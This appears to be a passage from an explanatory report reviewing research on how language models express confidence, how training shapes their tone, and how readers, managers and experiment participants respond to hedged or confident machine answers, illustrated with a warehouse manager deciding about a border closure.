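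*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reported that early chatbots seldom hedged unless asked to, and that when models did mark their confidence, they preferred phrases that made a claim stronger. The Columbia Journalism Review found similar results in March 2025 when it asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025).

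By late 2025, some models could hedge usefully if told to. Tao and colleagues asked a range of models short questions about obscure facts, first without any instruction to hedge and then with an instruction to hedge when uncertain, and scored the wording of the answers.

| Model | Calibration error, plain question | Calibration error, told to hedge | Discrimination, plain question | Discrimination, told to hedge |
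|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

These errors are large partly because the questions were so hard that GPT-5 mini got only about 20% of them right. On easier questions, its calibration error was about 0.25 even without the instruction.

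GPT-5's wording was almost no help in telling which of its answers were right, but its reported confidence was more useful, with a discrimination score of 0.72. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges were informative, but its reported confidence scored 0.49, no better than chance. So a manager can't assume that asking a model for a percentage will work better than asking for hedges, or the reverse.

A model's hedges also change with the situation it is writing for. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models but told them to play different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. The models sometimes expressed confidence in words, sometimes in numbers and sometimes not at all, and their calibration varied drastically, with errors as high as 44%. Asking a model to write a briefing for a senior official might well change how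 sure its report sounds, even when its evidence is the same.

### Models that reason before answering

Many current models reason at length before they answer, which often makes their stated confidence a better guide to whether they are right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the real chance of being right in five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 0.48 in the other models. A high correlation doesn't guarantee calibration, though, since a model that always overstated its chances by 20 points would have a correlation of 1. The models tested were more overconfident on harder tasks.

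*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score, which penalises overclaiming directly; lower is better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with little reasoning and 0.117 at its standard setting, but reasoning beyond that didn't help (0.121). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score the paper highlights, 0.103, while the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than answering "50%" every time. Both Gemini models are recent, so a manager can't tell from the release date whether a model's confidence is reliable.

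Reasoning can also make a model more confident without making it more accurate. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after solving each problem. On logic problems, Claude's calibration error rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 after, and its discrimination fell from 0.767 to 0.695. Confidence on trivia questions changed much less. Reaching a definite conclusion may raise the model's reported confidence whether or not the reasoning is sound.

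A model's written reasoning may sound hesitant for no good reason. Gani and colleagues compared two small open models with versions that other researchers had trained on worked solutions to maths and science problems. On graduate-level questions, the training cut the decisiveness of the Llama model's wording from 0.80 to 0.46, while one measure of its internal confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Its faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.53. The trained model had learned to question and correct itself in writing, and a reader who took this for real doubt would be misled. These scores cover the reasoning rather than the final answer, which may still be stated without hedging.

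### What a model means by "unlikely"

The manager might paste the specialist's paragraph into a chatbot and ask for a summary. The model may then interpret "unlikely but possible" differently than the specialist intended.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compares the probabilities that 19 models assigned to 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They rated the other expressions somewhat higher. The biggest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%.

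Because the models' figures are higher than people's, a person who reads "unlikely" in a model's answer will tend to infer a lower chance than the model's own figure. This gap may be larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones such as "likely", but the difference between the two groups averaged only about two percentage points, and Petridis and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

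Each model was also tested for consistency with itself: it was given a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the starting number on average. Four small models were off by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering "50" every time.

How a language model interprets someone else's hedge can depend on whether the claim is true. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave ten models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how likely the speaker thought the statement was. Seven of the ten interpreted words such as "likely" much as people do. But when the statement could be checked, its truth affected the models' answers far more than people's, even though the question was only about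 the speaker's belief. In one example, scientists believed two findings to be "probable". ChatGPT wrote a headline saying that scientists "conclude" the one about climate change, but only that a study "suggests" a "possible" link between vaccines and autism.

Readers may welcome that correction, but the same tendency would be harmful if the model had predicted that the crossing would close and then summarised a specialist who disagreed. The summary could make the specialist's 35% sound higher without the manager knowing. These were models from 2024, and the 2026 test can't show whether newer models still do this because it used words without any surrounding claim.

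In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked out how much confidence phrases such as "almost certain" should carry when GPT-4o uses them in its own answers, based on how often the answers with each phrase were correct. On a set of science questions, "almost certain" corresponded to 68%, compared with 92% for people. "Very likely" corresponded to 36%, compared with 85% for people, and "likely" corresponded to zero.

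The figure for "likely" can't be a general fact about GPT-4o, because it would mean that every answer containing the word was wrong. Several phrases also received the same value, which suggests that the method had few examples of each to learn from. It is safer to conclude that a table of what people mean by these phrases doesn't reliably convert a model's hedges into chances of being right. On a set of school maths problems, using such a table to judge GPT-4o's answers did worse than chance.

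A model could use hedges in its own way and still be useful, provided it used them consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models for this consistency. It measured each model's average internal confidence when using a given hedge, then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence when it used the hedge again. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 11 points on questions of the same kind and 26 points on questions of a different kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 8 and 12 points, but largely because its hedges all went with similar levels of confidence.

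Most models seemed to rank their hedges consistently from one task to another. Much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the consistency of the ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. If a model has been told to hedge when unsure, the manager can learn something from whether it hedged, but much less from whether it chose "likely" or "perhaps".

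### How training can produce a sure tone

Pretraining, the first stage of training, doesn't create much overconfidence. A model learns to predict a huge body of text, and its score depends on the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Kalai and colleagues show why this favours calibration. Let *L* be the average of −log *p*(*x*) over the training text, where *p*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to a text *x*. Take all the texts whose probability exceeds some threshold, multiply their probabilities by a factor *s*, and rescale so that everything sums to 1. The size of the slope of *L* at *s* = 1 equals the gap between the total probability the model gives those texts and their real share of the training text. If the gap isn't zero, a slight change in *s* will lower *L*, so training tends to close the gap.

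A model can be well calibrated after pretraining and still make errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, but its probabilities should roughly reflect that error rate. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after later training.

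Those later stages turn a text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. Ulmer and colleagues examined four public collections of such examples. In three, phrases that strengthen a claim outnumbered phrases that weaken it, although many phrases were ambiguous.

Next, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Suppose one answer is "The treaty dates from 1987" and the other is "The treaty may date from 1987, but I'm not sure". A rater who doesn't check the date will probably prefer the first. Developers then train a second program, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and it can learn to give hedged answers lower scores. Finally, they adjust the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and the assistant starts to hedge less.

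Direct evidence for the middle of this chain comes from Zhou and colleagues, who found that reward models scored plain statements higher than statements with phrases such as "I'm certain", and gave negative scores to statements with hedges. This fits Teigen and Juanchich's finding that people often trust a plain statement more than one marked as certain. If the raters responded in the same way, training would favour the style of the machine's report, which uses neither certainty phrases nor hedges. But the evidence for each step comes from different models and years, and developers don't publish enough about their newest models to show how much each step contributes to the tone.

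Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which training on human preferences made models' internal probabilities less calibrated but the confidence percentages they reported better calibrated. A model can therefore stop hedging and still give a sensible estimate of its confidence when asked.

Like the raters, the accuracy-only tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise favour confident answers. Two models might each know the answers to 600 out of 1,000 questions. If the first answers "I don't know" to the remaining 400 and the second guesses, getting 100 of them right, the first scores 60% and the second 70%. A developer choosing between them by accuracy would release the second, even though it also gave 300 false answers.

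### Training models to hedge accurately

Training can add hedges as well as remove them. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* without telling the model which answers were correct. They asked a model each question ten times, measured how much the answers agreed, and had another model add a hedge to each answer according to a fixed table. For example, an answer consistent with 55% to 70% of the others got "likely", and one consistent with 20% to 30% got "unlikely". They then trained the original model on its own answers with the hedges added.

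Training raised faithfulness from 0.52 to 0.78 in one open model with 13 billion parameters, while asking the untrained model to express uncertainty raised it only to 0.58. The improvement carried over to two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Some of the results read oddly. When asked who directed a film called *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. This answer is faithful because the model seldom gave that name, but a person would probably have said "I don't know".

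Another approach rewards a model for reporting its real chance of being right. Used alone, this reward can ruin accuracy. One model trained this way learned to give wrong answers with almost no confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training cut a model's calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 without reducing accuracy, which went from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score improved from 0.504 to 0.166. Reporting 36% confidence for every answer, roughly the model's overall accuracy, would have scored about 0.23, so the model had also learned to give higher confidence to answers that were more likely to be right.

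Reasoning models can be harder to train in this way because they tend to report nearly the same high confidence figure every time, so training has few different figures to reward or penalize. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first taught models to use a wider range of figures, based on their own repeated answers, and then applied the reward. Calibration and discrimination improved across 16 benchmarks.

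The gains don't always carry over to harder questions. Tao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to hedge, and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28 on ordinary factual questions but only from 0.78 to 0.76 on obscure ones. For some models, instructions help even less. Gani and colleagues found that prompts that had made ordinary models more faithful had almost no effect on the reasoning models they tested.

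### When the machine is the better source

A machine's confident tone doesn't matter much if the machine is right far more often than the specialist. The tone might even help by getting a good answer adopted. People who worry about confident machines can forget that an expert who hedges may also be less accurate.

The objection is correct when the manager only has to pick the likelier answer. Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time and the specialist 80%, and both report these rates accurately. If the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand and the machine and specialist use independent evidence, the machine will be right in about 69% of their disagreements, so the manager should believe it and its tone does no harm.

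Paying for the trucks is worthwhile only if the chance of closure is above 75%, so at 69% the manager should leave the stock where it is. If the machine's report sounds 99% certain and the manager takes it at face value, the combined chance rises to 96% and the manager sends the trucks. Moving the stock against this specialist's advice would be justified only if the machine were right more than about 92% of the time. Below that accuracy, overconfidence can lead to a bad decision even when the machine is the better source.

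Accuracy also varies between subjects much more than tone does. One of the small reasoning models that Gani and colleagues tested got 63% of the olympiad maths problems right and 6% of the questions on a very hard expert exam, but the decisiveness of its wording fell only from 0.83 to 0.68. Someone who had learned to trust it on the maths would get little warning from its tone on the exam.

One result from law is less worrying. On a set of legal reasoning tasks, a larger model called QwQ-32B was right 82% of the time, while its wording had an average decisiveness of 0.62. If anything, it sounded less sure than it should have. The comparison is rough because the wording came from the model's working, and no lawyers took the test. In the earlier comparison of GPT-4o with three lawyers, nobody checked whose advice was correct. Neither study therefore shows whom a client should follow when a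 model and a lawyer disagree.

The border question is even harder because it is a forecast. A model may have learned a historical fact from its training text, but not whether a crossing will close next week. Leading models don't necessarily overstate their confidence when they can't know the answer. On the questions in *ConfidenceBench* whose answers nobody could know, high-performing models tended to report 25%, the figure for "I don't know", even though their guesses were right far more often than that. *ConfidenceBench* describes this as underconfidence, and as preferable to overconfidence. A model like that might give the manager a modest figure for the chance of closure, if asked for one.

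## How a machine's stated confidence changes what people do

Suppose the manager asks the chatbot how sure it is, and it gives only a 60% chance that the crossing will close. Researchers test the effect of such hedging by keeping a machine's answers the same and varying how sure it sounds. People generally rely less on a machine that hedges. Whether they then make better decisions depends on which answers it hedges and how good their own judgment is.

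### Hedges that lower reliance

How often people rely on an answer can depend heavily on the phrase that introduces it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on answers 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. Another limitation is that the task simulated a trivia game and did not use real model outputs, as Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

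*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in a preregistered experiment with 404 people. When the system hedged in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but…", people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often, and their own answers became more accurate. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" had similar but weaker effects, which could be due to chance. This doesn't prove that first-person hedges work better, since one result can be statistically significant and another not even when the two barely differ. But a real difference would fit the research on human advisers, in which "I am uncertain" counted against the speaker more than "It is uncertain".

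Accuracy rose, so people must have avoided more errors by doubting the system than they made by rejecting its correct answers. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues attributed the improvement to people accepting fewer of the system's wrong answers, though people still accepted some.

### The calibration gap

The calibration gap is the difference between a model's internal confidence in an answer and its readers' confidence in that answer. Steyvers and colleagues measured it with 301 people and three models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers took each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

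In the first experiment, 122 people each read the model's answers to 40 questions, with its usual explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They never saw the model's internal confidence. The researchers then compared the readers' estimates with that internal confidence on calibration error and discrimination. The last column in each table below comes from a second experiment, which varied how sure the explanations sounded.

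| Calibration error (lower is better) | Model's internal confidence | Readers, usual explanations | Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | Model's internal confidence | Readers, usual explanations | Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence |
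|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Readers overestimated the models' accuracy and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence was a much better guide to which answers were right. One likely reason is that the researchers asked each model to explain the answer it had already chosen. The model then argued for that answer whether its internal confidence was 90% or 40%, and the arguments seemed equally fluent to readers who didn't know the subject.

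The choice of questions may partly explain the overestimation. The researchers picked questions from across the range of the model's confidence, so doubtful answers were much more common than usual. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% in a larger sample of 5,000. A reader who roughly knew the model's everyday accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident. Readers' difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones is harder to explain this way, because it doesn't depend on their general level of confidence.

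In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". These phrases strongly affected readers' confidence. Some explanations were long (typically 115 words for GPT-3.5), some were short (34 words), and some gave only the answer and the phrase. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. Discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. The answer stayed the same at every length, so length alone seems to have raised confidence, whereas on chatbot leaderboards longer answers may win votes because they are better.

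The figures for matched wording come from a simulation rather than a separate test. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings from cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match up to 65% confidence, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that. They chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which exaggerates the benefit. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, readers' calibration error for GPT-3.5 was 0.203 and their discrimination was 0.649. Matching the wording still helped, but only a little more than half as much as the tables suggest.

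The hedged explanations differed in content as well as tone, because the researchers had asked the models to explain why they were unsure. One short explanation of a physics answer ended by naming a different option as correct. To check whether tone alone mattered, the researchers had the models rewrite their usual explanations to sound more or less sure and showed the rewrites to another 81 people, with similar results.

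Better judgments about the model did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Matched wording helped them see which answers to doubt, but they didn't know enough to find better ones. The warehouse manager can consult the specialist's assessment, so a warning that the machine is unsure could be more useful.

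### Confident errors and hesitant right answers

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. After giving a first answer, participants saw a suggestion from a supposed AI and a note that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then change their answer. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on half the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had been right on about 26%.

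The paper reports how people responded as ratios of odds, which can be converted into rough percentages.

| AI's stated confidence | Corrected a wrong first answer when the AI was right | Gave up a right first answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | about 65% | about 30% |
| Medium | about 40% | about 7% |
| Low | about 15% | about 12% |

When a machine advised people on puzzles, high stated confidence made them more likely to follow both good and bad advice. Low stated confidence led people to keep many correct first answers, but also to reject most of the correct suggestions. The puzzles were too hard for most people to check the advice themselves, so they had little besides the stated confidence to judge it by.

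On eight puzzles, the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw its advice. On seven others, it was either right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence, and accuracy rose by only two points. Fregosi and colleagues call these sets calibrated and miscalibrated, but both are extreme cases, because the AI's confidence was either a perfect guide to whether it was right or consistently misleading. Most overconfident machines sound sure of nearly everything, so their tone carries little information about which answers are right.

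The percentages in the table give an idea of what such a machine would have done. If it had sounded highly confident on every puzzle, and its correct answers were no more common on the puzzles that people could already solve, the change in accuracy would have been about

0.50 × 0.74 × 0.65 − 0.50 × 0.26 × 0.30 ≈ 0.20.

The first term is the share of answers people would have corrected, and the second is the share they would have changed from right to wrong. The same method gives a gain of about 22 points when the confidence labels always match correctness and two points when they are reversed, close to what the researchers found. A machine that always sounded sure would therefore have helped nearly as much as one with perfect labels, mainly because these people had few right answers to lose. If they had been right 60% of the time on their own and had responded to the labels in the same way,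 a machine that always sounded sure would have added about four points and one with perfect labels about nine. Accurate hedges therefore matter more, relative to a confident tone, for people who already know a good deal.

People rated confident advice as more useful than hesitant advice (2.48 against 1.87 out of 4). They also rated the calibrated set slightly higher than the miscalibrated one (2.21 against 2.09). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed when the labels were misleading. This is possible, but everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so differences between the puzzles could also explain such a small gap. Those differences might also explain why people gave up fewer right answers at medium confidence than at low confidence.

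### When overstated confidence helps

A machine that overstates its confidence can improve people's accuracy if they would otherwise ignore too much of its good advice. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on four tasks with two possible answers per question, such as choosing the period of a painting or the city in a photograph. People marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the "AI" advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The advice was really the average of earlier participants' answers.

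In the first round, people moved their marker only about half the time. The researchers used these data to train a model of when people respond to advice and how far they move. They then searched for the change in stated confidence that would do most to improve people's final answers, using the formula

shown confidence = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(α|*A*| + β)).

Here *A* is the logarithm of the odds implied by the original confidence. A larger α makes the shown confidence rise faster with the original, and β sets the minimum shown confidence. If both equal 1, an original 50% appears as 73%, 70% as 86% and 90% as 96%. The formula never changes which answer the advice favours. The best fit included a large β, which suggests that people ignore advice below a certain level of confidence.

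New participants then received either the original or the exaggerated advice. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), reports that exaggeration raised accuracy by about 2% to 6%, depending on the task. People often ignored advice given with 60% or 70% confidence but responded to advice given with 80% or 90%. In a second test with British participants, exaggeration raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. Each task had only about 50 participants in each country, split between the two kinds of advice, so the figures for single tasks are uncertain, but the combined improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

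The reason it worked is that the advice was better than the people receiving it.

| Task | People alone | Advice | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | 63.7% | 90.1% | 26.4 |
| City in a photograph | 70.7% | 87.5% | 16.8 |
| Sarcasm in an online comment | 72.7% | 78.1% | 5.4 |
| A person's income level | 70.1% | 78.1% | 8.0 |

Suppose a machine answers a share *m* of questions correctly and a person answers a share *h* correctly. The share of questions that only the machine gets right, minus the share that only the person gets right, is always *m* − *h*. If a more confident tone makes the person adopt the machine's answer in an extra share *d* of disagreements, whether or not the machine is right, accuracy changes by *d*(*m* − *h*). If people adopted the machine's answer in an extra tenth of disagreements, accuracy would rise by about 2.6 points for paintings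 but only half a point for sarcasm.

The same formula applies when a machine hedges every answer. This makes *d* negative, so accuracy falls when the machine is better than the person and rises when the machine is worse. Hedging can do better only if it lowers reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones, which requires the machine to hedge its wrong answers more.

People may have underused the advice partly because the researchers understated its accuracy. They told first-round participants that it was about 80% accurate, but for paintings it was 90% accurate. If later participants read the same figure, exaggerated confidence would have offset that understatement. Giving the true accuracy might have achieved some of the same improvement without misleading anyone.

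Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users, and they don't recommend it for practical use. They did not test experts, or whether people would learn over time to discount a machine's exaggerated confidence. They measured improvement mainly by counting correct answers, which ignores how serious each kind of error is. Their participants also had no second adviser, like the specialist, whose dissent would have less influence.

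### Resistance to a confident accusation

A machine's confidence seemed to put people off in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025). The 373 participants each read ten statements about events such as car accidents and judged whether every one was true or a lie. Each statement came with a verdict from an invented AI lie detector, marked on a scale from a certain lie to a certain truth. The researchers told half of the participants that the detector was 89% accurate and the other half that it was 54% accurate, and made its verdicts fit those figures.

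People's ratings were further from the accurate AI detector's verdicts when it was more confident, especially when it called a statement a lie. The researchers had predicted the opposite. On a scale from 0 (lie) to 100 (truth), people's ratings were on average 19 points higher than the detector's when it judged a statement to be a lie, but only about five points lower when it judged a statement to be true.

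Part of this pattern comes from the scale. If someone ignored the AI and rated every statement 60, their ratings would be 15 points from a hesitant lie verdict (about 45) and 55 points from a very confident one (about 5). The gap grows with the AI's confidence even though the person isn't reacting to it. A rating can also move towards a confident verdict and still end up far from it.

The scale doesn't explain everything, however. The same indifferent person would also be further from very confident verdicts of truth than from hesitant ones, but real participants were about equally far from both. So they seem to have followed confident verdicts of truth more readily than confident accusations. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest unless they have a good reason not to, and that they hesitate to call someone a liar because a false accusation harms the accused.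 A number alone may not seem like a good enough reason to make that accusation. People who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies also deviated from it more.

When the detector was good, resisting it made people's judgments worse. The detector's discrimination was 0.90 on its own, but people using it reached only 0.76. They still benefited a good deal from it, since people using the poor detector reached only 0.57. Participants weren't paid for accuracy, and some of the finer differences between conditions disappeared when the researchers put back the participants they had excluded, mostly for failing attention checks. The result suggests that people are reluctant to accept a confident machine's verdict when it amounts to an accusation, not that confidence backfires in general. A forecast that a border will close doesn't accuse anyone, so the manager would probably be less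 reluctant to accept it.

### What AI advice does to people's own doubt

A machine's answer can also change how sure people are of themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), people planned events such as a camping trip or an office retreat, and rated their confidence in their own planning before and after each one. In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see a plan written by GPT-4, and those who declined gained more confidence in themselves. But people who decline help may differ from those who accept it, so the researchers assigned the advice at random in a second study of 300 people.

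They conclude from the second study that AI advice raises self-confidence, but the evidence for a general boost is weak. On average, self-confidence after the task was the same with and without advice. It depended less on people's confidence beforehand when they had advice, but this difference only just reached statistical significance. Since the averages were the same, advice most likely raised the confidence of people who started out unsure and slightly lowered that of people who started out sure. Advice made no difference to how confident people felt before a later event they planned alone.

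The AI's advice made people's plans more complete, but it also led them to overlook what it left out. Plans written with AI help contained 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for plans written without it. But Colombatto and colleagues had secretly removed three important steps from the advice. People who saw the advice included 18% of those steps in their plans, while people who worked alone included 25%.

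The effect on confidence was much larger in Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. They could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. Some could consult an AI, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers chose the questions because this model nearly always got them wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

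| Share of questions on which people declined to answer | No AI | AI | No AI, with payments | AI, with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Stored AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| The same, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| The same, with payment reminders instead of ratings | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| AI answers shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

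The fall from 44% to 3% comes from the second experiment, which had 310 participants. It is the largest of the five, but the other experiments had similar results. People rarely admitted ignorance when an AI answer was available, even if they hadn't asked for it.

Only the third experiment measured confidence. Without payments, people rated their confidence in their answers at 30 out of 100 on their own and 76 with AI, and they declined 17% of questions on their own and 1% with AI. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports this rise in confidence together with the fall from 44% to 3%, which comes from a different experiment.

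They were also less accurate. Across the experiments without payments, people got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% with AI. Some people using AI must have given up, or never worked out, answers they would have got right on their own.

The cost of this over-reliance can be estimated from the payments. In the fourth experiment, people without AI got 27% of questions right, got 32% wrong and declined to answer 41%, for an average loss of about 3 cents over six questions. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, for an average loss of about 36 cents. Paying for accuracy made people consult the AI less often, 4.5 times out of six rather than 5.3, and slightly improved their results, but they would still have done much better by declining every question.

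Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI was usually wrong. But it may have been reasonable for participants to rely on it, since they didn't know that the researchers had picked questions it got wrong. Leading models such as GPT-5.5 often got all but the hardest question right, so a person used to a good chatbot would expect a useful answer. The experiments therefore show how people behave when an AI is much less accurate than they assume, but not that people are generally wrong to answer with AI help.

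They also don't show that a confident tone caused the effect, because the researchers varied whether people had access to an AI answer, not how confident it sounded. A heavily hedged answer might have preserved more of people's own doubt, or having any answer might be enough to remove it. Marcoccia and colleagues describe related experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave that varied whether the AI was right. People who consulted an AI that made mistakes became less accurate but more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure removed this pattern.

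No longer feeling uncertain could matter more for the manager than misjudging the odds. A manager who thinks "I don't know whether the crossing will close" has a reason to read the specialist's paragraph carefully or phone the ministry, while one who already has an answer from the machine may do neither.

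## Evidence from real conversations and government work

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers chose the questions and participants had little to lose. A manager can ask a chatbot a second question, phone a colleague or ignore the answer, and usually nobody records which they did. The best evidence on what happens outside experiments comes from saved chatbot conversations, a study of British officials and a police assessment whose errors ended up before Parliament.

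### What people write back to chatbots

If a confident tone stops people from questioning machines, users should question confident answers less often than hesitant ones. Biswas and Lin tested this on the same conversations in which they had found many appeals to authority and few links. They paired each of 489,283 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity with the user's next message. The most recent answers were from October 2025. The users had either shared the conversations publicly or agreed to let researchers collect them.

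A language model labelled replies as checking if the user asked for a source or asked whether the answer was right, as challenging if the user called the answer wrong or offered a correction, and as accepting if the user simply carried on. About a quarter of the replies fitted none of these labels, often because the answer had contained nothing to check. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the rest.

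Users question chatbots fairly often, although the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower than the measured one. In samples of the labelled replies, a human reviewer agreed with 92% of the "challenging" labels and 89% of the "checking" labels, but only 81% of the "accepting" ones. People may also be more likely to publish a conversation in which the chatbot went wrong. Users questioned 30.3% of answers in the publicly shared conversations and 25.2% in the others.

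The table shows how often users checked or challenged an answer, relative to accepting it, when the answer had a given feature. A figure of 1.10 means this ratio was 10% higher than for similar answers without the feature.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Expresses strong certainty | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Mentions research, experts or another authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
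| Suggests that the user check | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Contains a disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Declines part or all of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |

The effects of tone are tiny. At the average rate of questioning, expressing uncertainty would raise the share of answers that users question from 28.7% to about 30%. Strong certainty made no detectable difference to how often users checked answers, and they disputed very confident answers slightly more often than others. In the weight-guessing experiment by Sah and colleagues, by contrast, people bought less than half as much feedback on a confident adviser as on a hesitant one. Participants had to give up a lottery ticket for that feedback, while asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" takes a few seconds, so people may need less reason to ask.

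The study may also understate the effect of tone because it measures tone crudely. A program looked for set phrases anywhere in an answer, so an answer that states its main claim flatly but includes "may be" in a side remark still counts as uncertain. By this measure, 62% of Grok's answers expressed uncertainty. In a check of about 20 answers that the program had marked as uncertain, roughly a quarter were not. The comparison is also observational. Models presumably hedge more on hard questions, and users might question those answers whatever the wording.

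Links illustrate why these figures don't show cause and effect. With slightly different statistical controls, answers that included a web address had a ratio of 1.73 for checking and 1.86 for challenging. But the randomised experiment by Ding and colleagues found that citations make people trust an answer more. Both results can be true if people who care about evidence are the ones who ask for links and then argue about their contents.

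Hedges seem more useful in conversations that began with a request for technical help, where users checked uncertain answers a little more often (1.08) and challenged them less often (0.86). A user who reads "this may be a driver problem" has an obvious next question to ask. If the answer had been "this is a driver problem" and the user found that it wasn't, they would say so.

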